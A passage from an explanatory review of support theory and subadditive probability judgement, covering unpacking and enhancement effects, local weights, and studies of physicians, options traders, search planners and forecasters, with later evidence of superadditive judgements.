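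The fault-tree experiments of 1978 had already produced the same contrast, since splitting a branch raised its share but adding detail underneath it barely did. The 1994 theory has trouble explaining the second result, because added detail is a form of unpacking and should add support. The 1997 version easily explains it if participants read the detail but still judged the branch as a single category.

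The revision makes the theory harder to refute, though. The 1994 version predicts that the answer for a list will equal the sum of the answers for its items, provided that each question spells out the alternatives. An experiment can refute that equality fairly easily. The 1997 version predicts only that the sum will be at least as large as the answer for the list, so it allows the sum to be larger by any amount.

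### The enhancement effect

The weight w has a similar problem. If it can take any value between 0 and 1, the theory fits every total from 100% up to almost any number, so a total of 150% supports it no more than a total of 110%. Koehler and colleagues therefore looked for a rule to predict when the weight is low.

They started with the case in which the weight is constant. If three rivals each have support 2 and the weight is 0.5, the residual for each is also 2, so each rival gets 50% and the total is 150%. If every rival's support doubles to 4, the residual doubles too, and each rival still gets 50%. With a constant weight, then, evidence that raises every rival's support by the same factor changes no judgement.

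The alternative they proposed is that the weight falls as the focal event gains support:

w = 1 − β × s(A), with β greater than 0.

The idea is that strong evidence for one possibility stops people from considering the others one by one. If a student looks very much like a psychologist, people treat "not psychology" as a single vague category. If she doesn't, they consider economics, political science and sociology in turn, and each gets closer to its full support. Setting β to 0.25 reproduces the example of the three job candidates and shows the effect of increasing the evidence for all of them.

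| Support of each rival | Weight of the residual | Judged probability of each rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 40% | 120% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 150% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 67% | 200% |

This growth in the total is the enhancement effect. It violates probability theory, because evidence that makes one rival more probable must make at least one other rival less probable. The straight-line rule can only be an approximation over a limited range, because in this example the weight reaches zero at support 4, where each of the three rivals becomes certain, and is negative beyond that.

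To test the rule, an experimenter needs a measure of support that does not come from the probabilities. Comparing two rivals gives only the ratio of their supports, which stays the same when both double. Koehler and colleagues therefore collected separate ratings of support in each of their five experiments. They acknowledge that these ratings have drawbacks. People may answer with a probability when asked how strongly the evidence supports something. If they are asked instead about a natural stand-in, such as how strong a sports team is, they may rate something that their probability judgements do not use.

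In the first experiment, nearly everyone's probabilities for four majors totalled more than 100%, even though the instructions had pointed out that giving a major 35% meant giving 65% to the student having some other major. The experiment varied the course, using two that are typical for a social scientist (Statistics and Western Civilization) and two that are not (French Literature and Modern Physics). A separate group of 46 students rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each of these subjects is related to each major and to the social sciences as a whole. Their instructions called them all "academic fields" so that nobody would try to estimate a probability.

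| Course | Average rating across the four majors | Highest rating for a single major | Rating for the social sciences as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.26 | 8.73 | 7.31 |
| Western Civilization | 6.53 | 7.26 | 6.91 |
| French Literature | 2.80 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| Modern Physics | 2.02 | 2.46 | 2.44 |

The judged probabilities of the four majors added up to more for the two typical courses than for the two atypical ones, as the rule predicts. Knowing that a student took statistics made all four majors seem more likely, although one of the four had to be correct whichever course she took.

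The last column of the table bears on how people evaluate a general description. Koehler and colleagues observe that the rating for the social sciences as a whole is generally closer to the highest rating than to the average, and they suggest that people thought of the one social science that suited the course best. The rating for the whole is clearly closer to the highest for French Literature and Modern Physics, barely so for Western Civilization, and not for statistics, where it is almost identical to the average. The whole is never rated anywhere near the sum of its parts, but the scale stops at 10 and can't accommodate a sum of 29, so the ratings can't show how far support falls short of additivity.

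A rival explanation is that participants confused two conditional probabilities. Asked how likely it was that a student who took statistics was majoring in economics, they may have answered how likely an economics major was to take statistics. Those inverse probabilities need not total 100% over the four majors. If most students of every social science take statistics, all four are high, and they would be higher for typical courses than for physics. This would produce the enhancement effect without discounting of the residual. Koehler and colleagues designed their third experiment to check for this confusion, and they still explained the effect by support.

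The remaining experiments changed the task, and the second asked for relative frequencies. In the fourth, participants judged the same set of majors again as they learned more about the student, so the evidence accumulated instead of one course replacing another. The fifth used two crime stories and measured support by how suspicious each suspect seemed. One story, summarised by Brenner and Koehler, had five possible murderers. Limited information implicated all five slightly, and fuller information implicated them more strongly. The probabilities of guilt added up to more with the fuller information, even though the number of murderers was the same. The linear rule fitted the data well in all five experiments.

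The effect also contradicts the older theories of non-additive belief. In Shafer's theory, total belief in a set of rival hypotheses rises towards 100% as evidence accumulates. Koehler and colleagues point out that this cannot be reconciled with totals that start above 100% and then rise. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen's "Baconian" probabilities, proposed in 1977, are also superadditive and fail for the same reason.

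### Weights for single rivals

The weight w applies to the residual as a whole, as if all the packed cases lost the same fraction of their support. Brenner and Koehler doubted this. In a five-film race for an Oscar, for example, a voter judging one nominee may think of *Titanic* immediately and forget the rest. They therefore gave each packed case its own weight. With four rivals A, B, C and D, the support for the residual is

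s(not A) = w(B, not A) × s(B) + w(C, not A) × s(C) + w(D, not A) × s(D),

where w(B, not A) is the weight that B carries inside "not A". They call these local weights, and call the single weight for the whole residual the global weight.

Suppose four candidates are running for office, an incumbent with support 8 and challengers with support 4, 2 and 1. A voter judges how likely the weakest challenger is to win. Within the residual hypothesis, "someone else wins", she gives the incumbent a weight of 1, the strongest challenger 0.8 and the middle one 0.5. The residual then has support 8 + 3.2 + 1 = 12.2, compared with 14 at full weight, so the global weight is 12.2/14, or 0.87. That is higher than the plain average of the three local weights, 0.77, because the incumbent has the highest weight and contributes most of the support. The voter judges the weakest challenger's probability of winning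 to be 1/13.2, or 7.6%, whereas full weights would give 1/15, or 6.7%.

Brenner and Koehler then proposed properties that local weights might have. Local subadditivity requires that no weight exceeds 1, so packing never increases the support that any packed case contributes. The original theory was less strict and allowed one case to gain from packing as long as the others lost more. Another property is that if one shared case counts for less in one residual than in another, all the shared cases do. For example, if the middling challenger counts for less inside "not the incumbent" than inside "not the weakest candidate", the strong challenger does too. Local enhancement adds that every shared rival should count for less when the focal candidate is strong.

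The election shows why this might happen. A voter who considers the popular incumbent may think only of reasons he could lose, such as allegations about his business dealings. These allegations count against him but do not support any particular challenger. When the same voter considers the weakest candidate, she is more likely to think of each rival's strengths in turn, perhaps the incumbent's advantage in office, one challenger's well-funded campaign and another's popularity with the media.

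None of these properties follows from support theory's basic assumptions, so an experiment that contradicted one would not refute the theory. They are additional assumptions about psychology, much as an economist may assume a particular shape for the value of money without changing the theory of choice. In four experiments, Brenner and Koehler found that local weights depended both on the case and on the residual that contained it. A linear model of the weights accounted for nearly all the variance in the judgements. A simple model of the weights matters more than the weights themselves, because four rival hypotheses already require 12 local weights, and a good fit would prove little if every weight were free to vary.

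Brenner and Koehler deliberately made the weights depend on the residual rather than the focal event. In their experiments the two are equivalent, because "not A" is only ever the alternative to A. They differ for a description such as "B or C", which could be the alternative to A in one question and to D in another. If its weights depended on the focal event, the same words would have different amounts of support in the two questions.

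The formula would fail if s(B) changed depending on what B is competing with. It implies that odds multiply. If someone judges one cyclist three times as likely to win as a second, and the second twice as likely to win as a third, the first must be six times as likely to win as the third, a probability of 6/7, or 86%, in a contest between those two. Psychologists call this independence assumption the product rule. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* tested it by asking participants to judge a cyclist's chances in a simulated race, and their answers violated the rule systematically. If that result is general, support depends partly on the comparison, and a single number for each description is too simple.

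Support theory also uses one number for both what a person takes a description to mean and how much evidence she sees for it. Narens separates the two. He gives each description a semantic representation, which is the event that the words name in English, and a cognitive representation, which is what the person has in mind when she estimates the probability. These can conflict. "Brazil" names part of what "South American country" names, but the longer phrase could call up a narrower idea than "Brazil" does. An event and its opposite together cover every possibility, but a person's ideas of them need not. In the car experiment, a student's idea of "the battery" and her idea of "something other than the battery" could both leave out the starting system.

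## Tests on doctors, traders and insurance buyers (1993 to 2012)

The experiments behind support theory mostly used students, who knew little about what they judged and had nothing at stake. Doctors, options traders and search planners judge uncertain events for a living, and their answers show how far knowledge and financial stakes reduce subadditivity. Tversky and Koehler first studied doctors, working with the physician Donald Redelmeier and Varda Liberman of the Open University of Israel.

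### Four medical cases

In the first case, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 22-year-old Hollywood actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Fifty-nine junior hospital doctors at Stanford estimated the chances of several diagnoses. A randomly chosen half saw a short list of two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half saw a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctors all knew that the patient had only one condition and that their estimates should total 100%. The averages for ectopic pregnancy below are 100% minus the sum of the published figures.

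| Diagnosis | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% (one label) | 69% (three diagnoses and "none of the above") |

Both groups of doctors had the same patient and the same training, but those given the longer list assigned 19 more percentage points to the diagnoses that the short list had left unnamed. The fault-tree study found the same effect with a larger discount. "None of the above" had about 0.45 of the support of its contents, compared with 0.19 for the students' last branch.

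When appendicitis was named, gastroenteritis lost about half of its share and ectopic pregnancy only about a fifth. This fits support theory less well, because naming appendicitis should not change the support for either diagnosis, so both should shrink in the same proportion. With some 30 doctors per group, the difference could be chance, or it could mean that appendicitis competes more directly with gastroenteritis, another common cause of abdominal pain.

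The second case rules out the possibility that a busy doctor had forgotten pelvic inflammatory disease until seeing it on the list. Fifty-two expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old retired farmer admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
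| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The outcomes are stretches of a single timeline, and no physician can forget that a patient might live for five years. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore attribute the excess to each question drawing the physician's attention to one stretch and leaving the others vague. The last two figures alone total 124%. With about 13 physicians per question, the total for all four is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval, 134% to 194%, is far above 100%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

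The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take their own question as a hint that its outcome was likely. They might still have overrated whatever outcome they were asked about, so the researchers gave the same case to 149 fourth-year medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and the others judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99% (confidence interval 94% to 104%). The students therefore did not inflate whatever they were asked about, although putting the survive-or-die question to the physicians would have been a cleaner test.

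In the fourth case, 148 students, again fourth-years in Toronto, had to decide whether to order a CAT scan of the head. The patient was a 43-year-old journalist with a fever and headache. She had had lupus, an autoimmune disease, for 15 years and was taking steroids for it. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible. One version of the text mentioned only sinusitis as an example. The other added an inflammation of the brain's blood vessels, lupus affecting the brain, an infection inside the skull and a bleed beneath its lining. Of the students who read the first version, 20% said they would order the scan, compared with 32% of those who read the second.

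This shows that a list can change what people do, but it is weaker evidence about how people judge probability, because the students never said how likely they thought each diagnosis was. They may also have taken the examples as advice from whoever wrote the case. The researchers' replies to that objection rest on the two-outcome result and on what the Tel Aviv physicians knew, so they do not apply here. The study also does not establish which group ordered the right number of scans. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that clinicians break down the alternatives to the diagnosis they favour and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail.

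Later researchers have more often tested the idea in new settings than rerun these questions. Hill cites a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues, in which 65% of physicians gave subadditive estimates for the causes of chest pain in a hypothetical patient. Unlike the Tel Aviv averages, this figure shows what share of individual doctors were subadditive. In the same year, Leaf Van Boven and Nicholas Epley extended unpacking to blame. Their participants wanted to punish a polluting oil refinery more when the description listed asthma, lung cancer and throat cancer among the respiratory diseases it caused than when it mentioned only "all varieties" of respiratory disease. Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a preregistered replication of a related effect, which concerns how a question divides up the possibilities.

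### Paying more for less insurance

If listing an event's possible causes raises its judged probability, it should also raise the amount people will pay to insure against it. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people about hypothetical policies. People offered more for hospital insurance that covered "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered a stay "for any reason", even though the second policy would also pay for stays with other causes, such as a normal birth. They also offered more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for flight insurance against death from any cause.

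The hospital policies differ mainly in wording, so the higher price is an unpacking effect. The flight policies cover different events, one of which includes the other, so the higher price for terrorism cover is a disjunction fallacy in pricing. Support theory allows this fallacy, just as it allows people to rank "Brazil" above "South American country".

Risk aversion cannot explain either result. However much a traveller fears a loss, a policy that pays whenever the narrower one does, and in other cases too, cannot be worth less to her. The choices were hypothetical, but Johnson and colleagues also give examples from insurance markets that suggest buyers make the same mistakes with their own money. These examples are not conclusive, because real policies differ in more than their wording.

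### Separating belief from attitude to risk

Most prices do not violate the rules so clearly. Someone might offer $30 each for bets on two events and $42 for a single bet that pays if either event happens. Her beliefs may be subadditive, or she may have additive beliefs and an unusual attitude to risk.

Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, gives an example in which a person's prices for bets differ from her probabilities. She puts a value of $300,000 on a bet that pays $1 million if A happens, and the same value on the opposite bet. If prices were probabilities, as de Finetti proposed, she would give A and its opposite 30% each. But she may well think each is 50% likely and value the bets at less than $500,000 because she dislikes risk. A trader who added her two prices would conclude that she would exchange a certain $1 million for $600,000, which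 she would never do.

Attitudes to risk can also make prices subadditive. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people choosing between gambles multiply the value of a prize by a decision weight instead of its probability. They give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and high ones too little. Tversky and Fox (1995), in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, extended this to events with unknown probabilities through a principle called bounded subadditivity. Under this principle, an event matters more when it makes an impossible prize possible, or a possible prize certain, than when it only makes a possible prize more or less likely.

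Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, combined this with support theory in a two-stage model. A person first judges the probability of the event, and then converts that judgement into a decision weight as if it were a known chance. The value of a bet that pays x dollars if A happens is

V(x, A) = v(x) × w(P(A)),

where P(A) is the judged probability of A, w turns a probability into a decision weight, and v is the value of money to the person. Support theory describes the first stage and prospect theory the second.

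An invented example separates the two distortions. Two exclusive events each have a true probability of 25%, and each bet pays $100. Suppose v(x) = x, and the weights are 0.30 for a probability of 25%, 0.37 for 40% and 0.42 for 50%. Someone with subadditive beliefs judges each event 40% likely but their disjunction only 50% likely.

| Beliefs | Weights | Price of each part | Both parts | Price of the whole |
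|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Equal to probabilities | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| Additive | Distorted | $30 | $60 | $42 |
| Subadditive | Equal to probabilities | $40 | $80 | $50 |
| Subadditive | Distorted | $37 | $74 | $42 |

The prices in the last three rows are all subadditive, so researchers cannot identify the cause from prices alone. They can do so by also asking each person to judge the event's probability and to price bets with known chances. If a basketball fan thinks her team is 40% likely to win, and values a 40% chance of $100 at $37, the model predicts that she will also value a bet that pays $100 if the team wins at $37. This prediction needs no assumption about the shape of v or w, because the fan's prices for known chances already reflect both.

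### Basketball fans and options traders

Fox and Tversky tested the model during the 1995 professional basketball playoffs. Fans stated how much money they considered equivalent to a bet on the draw of one poker chip from an urn, and to a bet that a given team, division or conference would win the championship. They also judged the probability of each of these wins and completed a separate task that measured their aversion to risk.

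The rival theory was expected utility, in which a person has additive probabilities P and a utility U for money. The price C of a bet that pays x if event A occurs satisfies U(C) = P(A) × U(x). If the person is risk-averse, this implies the partition inequality: the prices of bets on the parts of an event cannot total more than the price of a bet on the whole event. For example, if U is the square root, a 25% chance of $100 is worth $6.25. Bets on four equally likely outcomes, one of which must occur, are then worth $25 in total, although together they are certain to pay $100. A risk-neutral person would price them at $25 each, for a total of $100.

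The fans' prices violated this inequality, in agreement with the two-stage model. A second study used a simulated economy, so that everyone had the same information and the experimenters knew the true probabilities. Participants judged how economic indicators would move and priced bets on them. When the possibilities were split in two, the judged probabilities totalled nearly 100% and the prices satisfied the partition inequality. With finer splits, the probabilities totalled more than 100% and the prices violated the inequality.

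The finer splits alone do not prove that beliefs were responsible. With the weights in the table, even someone with perfectly additive beliefs would value four outcomes, each with a 25% chance of paying $100, at $30 each, or $120 in total for a certain $100. The stronger evidence is that judged probabilities were also subadditive and predicted the prices.

Tests on traders come closer to isolating belief, because most traders do not distort known chances. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional options traders to price two kinds of bet. On bets with stated probabilities, the traders' prices matched expected value, so they priced a 30% chance of $150 at about $45. On bets that depended on future stock values, their prices were subadditive and violated expected utility. Fox and colleagues attribute the violation to subadditive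 beliefs, as in the third row of the table.

*Value Function Elicitation* (Fox and Wakker, 1999) describes a flaw in their method. The original study offered traders gambles with two possible prizes, each with a probability of one in six. A change in the larger prize balanced a change of the same dollar amount in the smaller one, and the researchers concluded that the traders valued every extra dollar equally. That conclusion follows under expected utility and the original 1979 version of prospect theory. In the later, cumulative version, the larger prize has the weight w(1/6) and the smaller one w(2/6) − w(1/6). If those weights differ, equal dollar changes balance only if the value function for money is curved.

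Fox and Wakker still accept the conclusion, with good reason. In the two matching tasks, 75% and 80% of the traders answered according to expected value, and so did the same traders when they later priced a $150 prize at chances from 10% to 90%. Distorted weights could produce those answers only if, for most traders, a curved value of money exactly cancelled the distortion. The main result also holds for a wide range of curves. If the value of x dollars is x raised to some power, the traders' weights for familiar stocks remain subadditive for any power from 0.01 to 1.72.

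Experience with money therefore seems to have corrected traders' errors in the second stage of the model but not in the first. A trader who can calculate an expected value still needs a probability, and for stocks he has to estimate it himself. Earlier experiments with dice and lotteries also produced mostly additive answers, so subadditivity may depend on whether the chance can be calculated. Whether competition between traders, as in prediction markets, removes the remaining error is a separate question.

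The two-stage model also relies on the probabilities people state, which economists tend to mind more than psychologists do. Wakker considers introspection and verbal reports a controversial basis for a theory, and prefers to measure everything through choices. He and Daniel Deneffe devised a method that first measures the value of money, by finding changes in prizes that a person treats as equally good improvements, and then obtains the weights from further choices. Two experiments that used this method also found non-additive weights. However, choices alone do not show whether such a weight comes from belief or from attitude to risk, and the two-stage model uses stated probabilities to separate them.

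### Lost hunters and political forecasts

Hill's search-and-rescue planners had to judge a physical area, and their work shows the harm that subadditive estimates can do. In North America, planners divide a search area into segments and assign a probability to each segment and to "the rest of the world". They average their figures to choose where to search first. Averaging cancels errors that differ from planner to planner but not an error that most of them share.

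Rescaling the figures to total 100% doesn't solve the problem. Hill's first group gave the five segments a total of 107% and "outside" 16%, so rescaling lowers "outside" to 13%. The second group gave the search area 78% and the five ways out a total of 72%, so rescaling puts "outside" at 48%. Both groups of planners had the same map and the same missing man, and the result depends mostly on whether they had divided up the area inside or outside the boundary.

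When the planners gave general figures again at the end, the two groups differed much less, at 14% and 22% for "outside". Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the side they had broken down, but even a small difference can matter after a failed search. If the planners give the searched area probability s, and the search would have found the man there with probability d, the probability that he is outside becomes

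new P(outside) = old P(outside) / (1 − d × s).

Suppose a team searches the whole area without finding him, and the search had an 80% chance of finding him if he was there. If the team began with a 14% probability that he was outside the area, that probability rises to 0.14/(1 − 0.8 × 0.86), or 45%, and the team still has more reason to look inside. If it began with 22%, the probability rises to 59%, and the team should start looking elsewhere.

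Hill writes that planners most often fail to find someone in reasonable time because the person has left the area and the planners extend the search too late. He suggests that they could first consider how the person might have left, or that half of them could do this while the others judge the segments. He also warns against giving this possibility too much weight, because searchers often walk past a lost person and may need to search the same ground again.

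Experience did not help. The planners averaged 13.5 years in search and rescue, and all had formal training in assigning these probabilities. Hill compared the 16 who had planned at least 15 searches with the 16 who had planned ten or fewer. The sum of the parts exceeded the whole by an average of 42 points among the more experienced planners and 36 points among the others, a difference well within chance. The more experienced planners also raised their general estimate more often after breaking it down (8 of 16, against 3 of 16), but that difference could also be chance.

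Considering more possibilities is a common remedy for overconfidence, but it can lead political forecasters into the same error. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory of history and preferred settled explanations tended to reject the idea that events could easily have gone another way. Many could still surprise themselves when the researchers encouraged them to imagine particular alternatives. The more effort they put into this, the more likely they were to assign too much probability to too many scenarios.

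In one exercise on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, experts judged, for successive days of the crisis, the probability of a peaceful ending and of a more violent one. The two probabilities added up to only slightly more than 100%. When experts instead judged six specific kinds of violent ending, the probabilities of these and the peaceful ending added up to well over 100%. The judgements about the heart patient showed the same pattern.

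In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes similar exercises about the future, in which experts considered scenarios for Canada and Japan. He divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the exercises inflated their probabilities more, apparently because foxes took each scenario more seriously. The training for a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run therefore taught forecasters to generate more possible futures and warned them against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%.

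## When the whole is judged likelier than its parts (1999 to 2022)

The political forecasters gave exclusive outcomes too much probability in total. Support theory can explain any such excess, because it allows for people discounting possibilities that a question groups together. It explains errors in the other direction less well. According to the theory, the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite total exactly 100%, and spelling out the cases of a general description never lowers its support. From the late 1990s, psychologists found exceptions to both claims.

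### Opposites that do not total 100%

The 100% total holds for any values of support, so an exception cannot be explained by participants seeing the evidence in an unusual way. In 1999 Macchi, Osherson and Krantz reported two-way splits in which the parts totalled less than the whole. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, attribute this to naming cases that had little support.

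An experiment by McKenzie (1998), summarised in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, suggests how such totals come about. Participants learned the symptoms of two invented diseases, zimosis and puneria. Some learned which disease each symptom pointed to. Others learned, for each disease separately, whether each symptom was a sign of it. Both groups then judged patients they knew had exactly one of the diseases. The first group's probabilities for the two diseases largely added up to 100%. In the second group, the sum tended to exceed 100% when the symptoms fitted both diseases and to fall below 100% when they fitted neither.

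People would answer this way if they judged each disease partly against its actual rival and partly against some fixed standard, such as a typical patient. An illustrative formula is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + v × s(B) + (1 − v) × k),

where k is the support of the standard and v, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the actual rival. With v = 1 this is the ratio formula. The table uses v = 0.5 and k = 3, and gives both diseases the same support.

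| Support of each disease | Total under the ratio formula | Each disease, with a fixed standard | Total, with a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (symptoms fit neither) | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 (symptoms fit both) | 100% | 57% | 114% |

Defenders of support theory could reply that people who learned the diseases separately were comparing zimosis with "not zimosis" rather than with puneria. The two questions would then involve different pairs of descriptions, so the ratio formula would still hold. But an experimenter could then no longer tell from the question which descriptions a person was comparing, and the theory would not firmly predict a total of 100%.

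Other psychologists changed support theory's formula. In 2001 one group extended it to allow for people processing the focal event and its alternative asymmetrically. In their experiments, the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite totalled more than 100% in some cases and less in others, and the revised formula predicted these judgements from ratings of the evidence better than the original did. This is a modest success, since a more flexible formula usually fits better. In 2003 Narens offered a new mathematical foundation in which each description has two strengths, one as the focal event and one as the context for judging something else, so the probabilities of two opposites need not total 100%.

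Answering in numbers may also make people look more consistent than they are. Windschitl argued that anyone who gives one of two candidates a 30% chance can see that 70% remains for the other, and so weighs the evidence for both. He gave 440 students at Iowa State University stories in which exactly one of several possibilities was true, and varied whether the evidence for all of them was strong or weak. In one story, two politicians competed for an award. Among students who answered in percentages, the two politicians' chances added up to an average of 99% when both were poor candidates and 105% when both were strong. Other students chose from 11 phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain", which Windschitl scored from 0 to 10, and their average total rose from 10.3 to 12.4. These scores do not convert into percentages, but the total should not have risen if greater certainty about one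 politician always meant less certainty about the other.

On this reading, the ratio formula correctly describes the numbers people report but not the certainty that guides their behaviour. Most of the evidence for support theory would still stand, because it consists of such numbers. The two-stage model would be harder to defend, since it assumes that people use the probabilities they state to choose between bets. Windschitl's next experiment supports this worry. Asking participants for numeric probabilities before a choice shifted their choices towards treating the two possibilities as complementary.

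The percentages also provide little support for the enhancement effect. In a story with four suspects, the students' totals averaged 132% with both weak and strong evidence, whereas Koehler and colleagues' rule predicts a higher total with strong evidence.

### Untypical cases lower the estimate

To test the claim that unpacking never reduces support, Hadjichristidis and his colleagues varied which cases a question named. Their participants were 162 first-year students at universities in England and the United States. One question concerned Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. For others, the question named tarantulas "or some other types of pets", or horses "or some other types of pets". Tarantulas are a typical example of a pet that a child like Sarah might hate,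 and horses are not. Two more groups spent a minute memorising a list of words that included the typical or the untypical example, then answered the general question.

Each student judged eight such events, and the researchers dropped one because students' ratings of its examples contradicted the researchers' own. The averages over all the events were as follows.

| Version of the question | Average judgement |
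|---|---|
| General description | 56.2 |
| Typical case named | 57.3 |
| Untypical case named | 44.6 |
| General description, after memorising the typical case | 55.1 |
| General description, after memorising the untypical case | 55.0 |

Naming a typical case made almost no difference, but naming an untypical one lowered the judgement by nearly 12 points. If we treat each average as a single judgement, the ratio formula implies that the description with the untypical case had 0.63 times the support of the general description. Both versions of support theory require this ratio to be at least 1. The memory task also counts against the idea that lists work mainly by reminding people of possibilities, because having horses in mind did not affect judgements unless the question also mentioned them.

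The Sarah example is not a perfect test, because the rule covers only exclusive cases and she could hate both horses and some other pet. Causes of death avoid this objection. In an earlier experiment that Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe, students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, again found additive judgements for typical cases and superadditive ones for untypical cases. They concluded that support theory, as it then stood, could not account for this. Rottenstreich had helped Tversky revise the theory in 1997, so this was partly a concession by one of its developers.

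A participant might take the mention of horses as a clue that the experimenter meant some unusual category of pets. Hadjichristidis and colleagues answer that every version of the question stated the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", which fixes what the category must include. They accept that the result depends on how people interpret categories. In their view, people always think of a category through its typical members, and naming an atypical member adds it to what they judge.

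They suggest that small changes would let support theory accommodate these results. Support could be negative for some cases, the cases in a list could replace the ones a person would otherwise have thought of, or the support of a list could be the average of the support of its items. Averaging also explains why people in Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood (1999) saw more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". If "journalist" has support 5 and "realtor" has support 1, averaging gives "journalist or realtor" a support of 3, less than "journalist" alone, while adding gives 6. Carlson and Yates had proposed averaging for "or" in 1989.

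This result is impossible for an explicit list under the 1994 theory, but technically possible under the 1997 version. Anchoring on "journalist" cannot explain it, because people who then allow for "realtor" only adjust upwards. The effect disappeared when the question was about a randomly selected American instead of Linda. Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they think about frequencies.

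That division would preserve the best examples of unpacking. Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted that listing cases would raise the judgement in three problems, and had found that it did in two. One was the homicide problem. In the other, people judged that a trial was more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to end without a guilty verdict. A hung jury is a real way for the event to happen and is easy to overlook, so it makes sense to add its support.

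Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people interpret both short and long descriptions too narrowly. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai summarise the resulting predictions in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. Mentioning typical cases doesn't change the judgement, because people would have thought of them anyway. Untypical cases take the place of typical ones, so they lower the judgement if they have little support and raise it if they have a lot. The 2004 experiments confirmed these predictions. The later paper also found, in four experiments with 1,115 people in total, that events generally seemed more likely when described with dissimilar examples than with similar ones. One question was whether an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city", and the version with similar examples named Warsaw, Budapest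 and Prague. The researchers had matched the cities for typicality and support, so neither explains the difference.

Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, propose another reason why a list can lower a judgement. In six studies, detail often made an event seem less likely, especially if people could already call the details to mind easily. They argue that a longer description is harder to process and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. This difficulty could be added to support theory as another influence on support, but only if the theory dropped its rule that unpacking never reduces support.

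### Support that depends on the rival

The ratio formula's independence assumption failed in the cyclist experiment, and *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* traces the failure to similarity between the riders. If two riders are similar in one respect, people give more weight to their differences in other respects. If riders A and B climb equally well but A sprints slightly faster, A's sprinting advantage may matter a lot in this comparison but much less when A races someone with a very different climbing record, so no single value of s(A) fits both comparisons.

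In Cai (2020), participants saw riders' sprinting and climbing statistics and judged either a target rider's or its main competitor's chance of having won a race. With only these two in the race, the judgements were similar. When a third rider who was clearly inferior to the target joined them, people gave the target a better chance than the competitor. When the third rider resembled the target, they gave the target a worse chance than the competitor. Both shifts appeared whether people answered in percentages or in words.

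The inferior rider also raised the target's judged chance outright on the verbal scale, though not in percentages. Windschitl and Chambers had reported this "dud effect" in 2004. The effect seems bizarre because another opponent cannot improve anyone's chance of winning. The ratio formula can reproduce it if the two opponents together have less support than the strong one had alone. If the target and competitor each have support 4, the target's judged chance is 4/8, or 50%. If a dud with support 1 joins the race and people average the two opponents, their support is 2.5 and the target's judged chance rises to 4/6.5, or 62%.

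Brenner and Koehler's local weights could produce the same figure if each opponent had half weight. They can also explain why the target and competitor no longer seem equal, if a third rider has more weight against one than against the other. Defenders of the theory can therefore keep the formula, but the weights would fit the opposite pattern just as easily unless they are predicted from something other than the judgements.

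### Lists that give each cause a probability

With the lists discussed so far, people had to decide how likely each case was. In *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), Karmarkar and Kupor tested what happens when the list gives the probabilities. They told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single species of flea. Another read about seven species that could each transmit the infection. A third group also read the chance of infection from each of the seven species, such as 8%, and these chances added up to 58%. All participants then marked the likelihood of infection on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

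The average was 56.2 for the single species, 61.1 for the seven species without probabilities and 47.9 for the seven with them. The rise to 61.1 is the usual effect of unpacking, and it occurred even though everybody had seen the total. The fall to 47.9 is the opposite effect, and even a tiny additional cause can produce it. People who read that a medicine gives 70% of patients a headache through one protein rated a headache at 7.52 out of 10. Others, who were also told that it gives another 0.001% a headache through a second protein, rated it at only 6.92, although the total was slightly higher.

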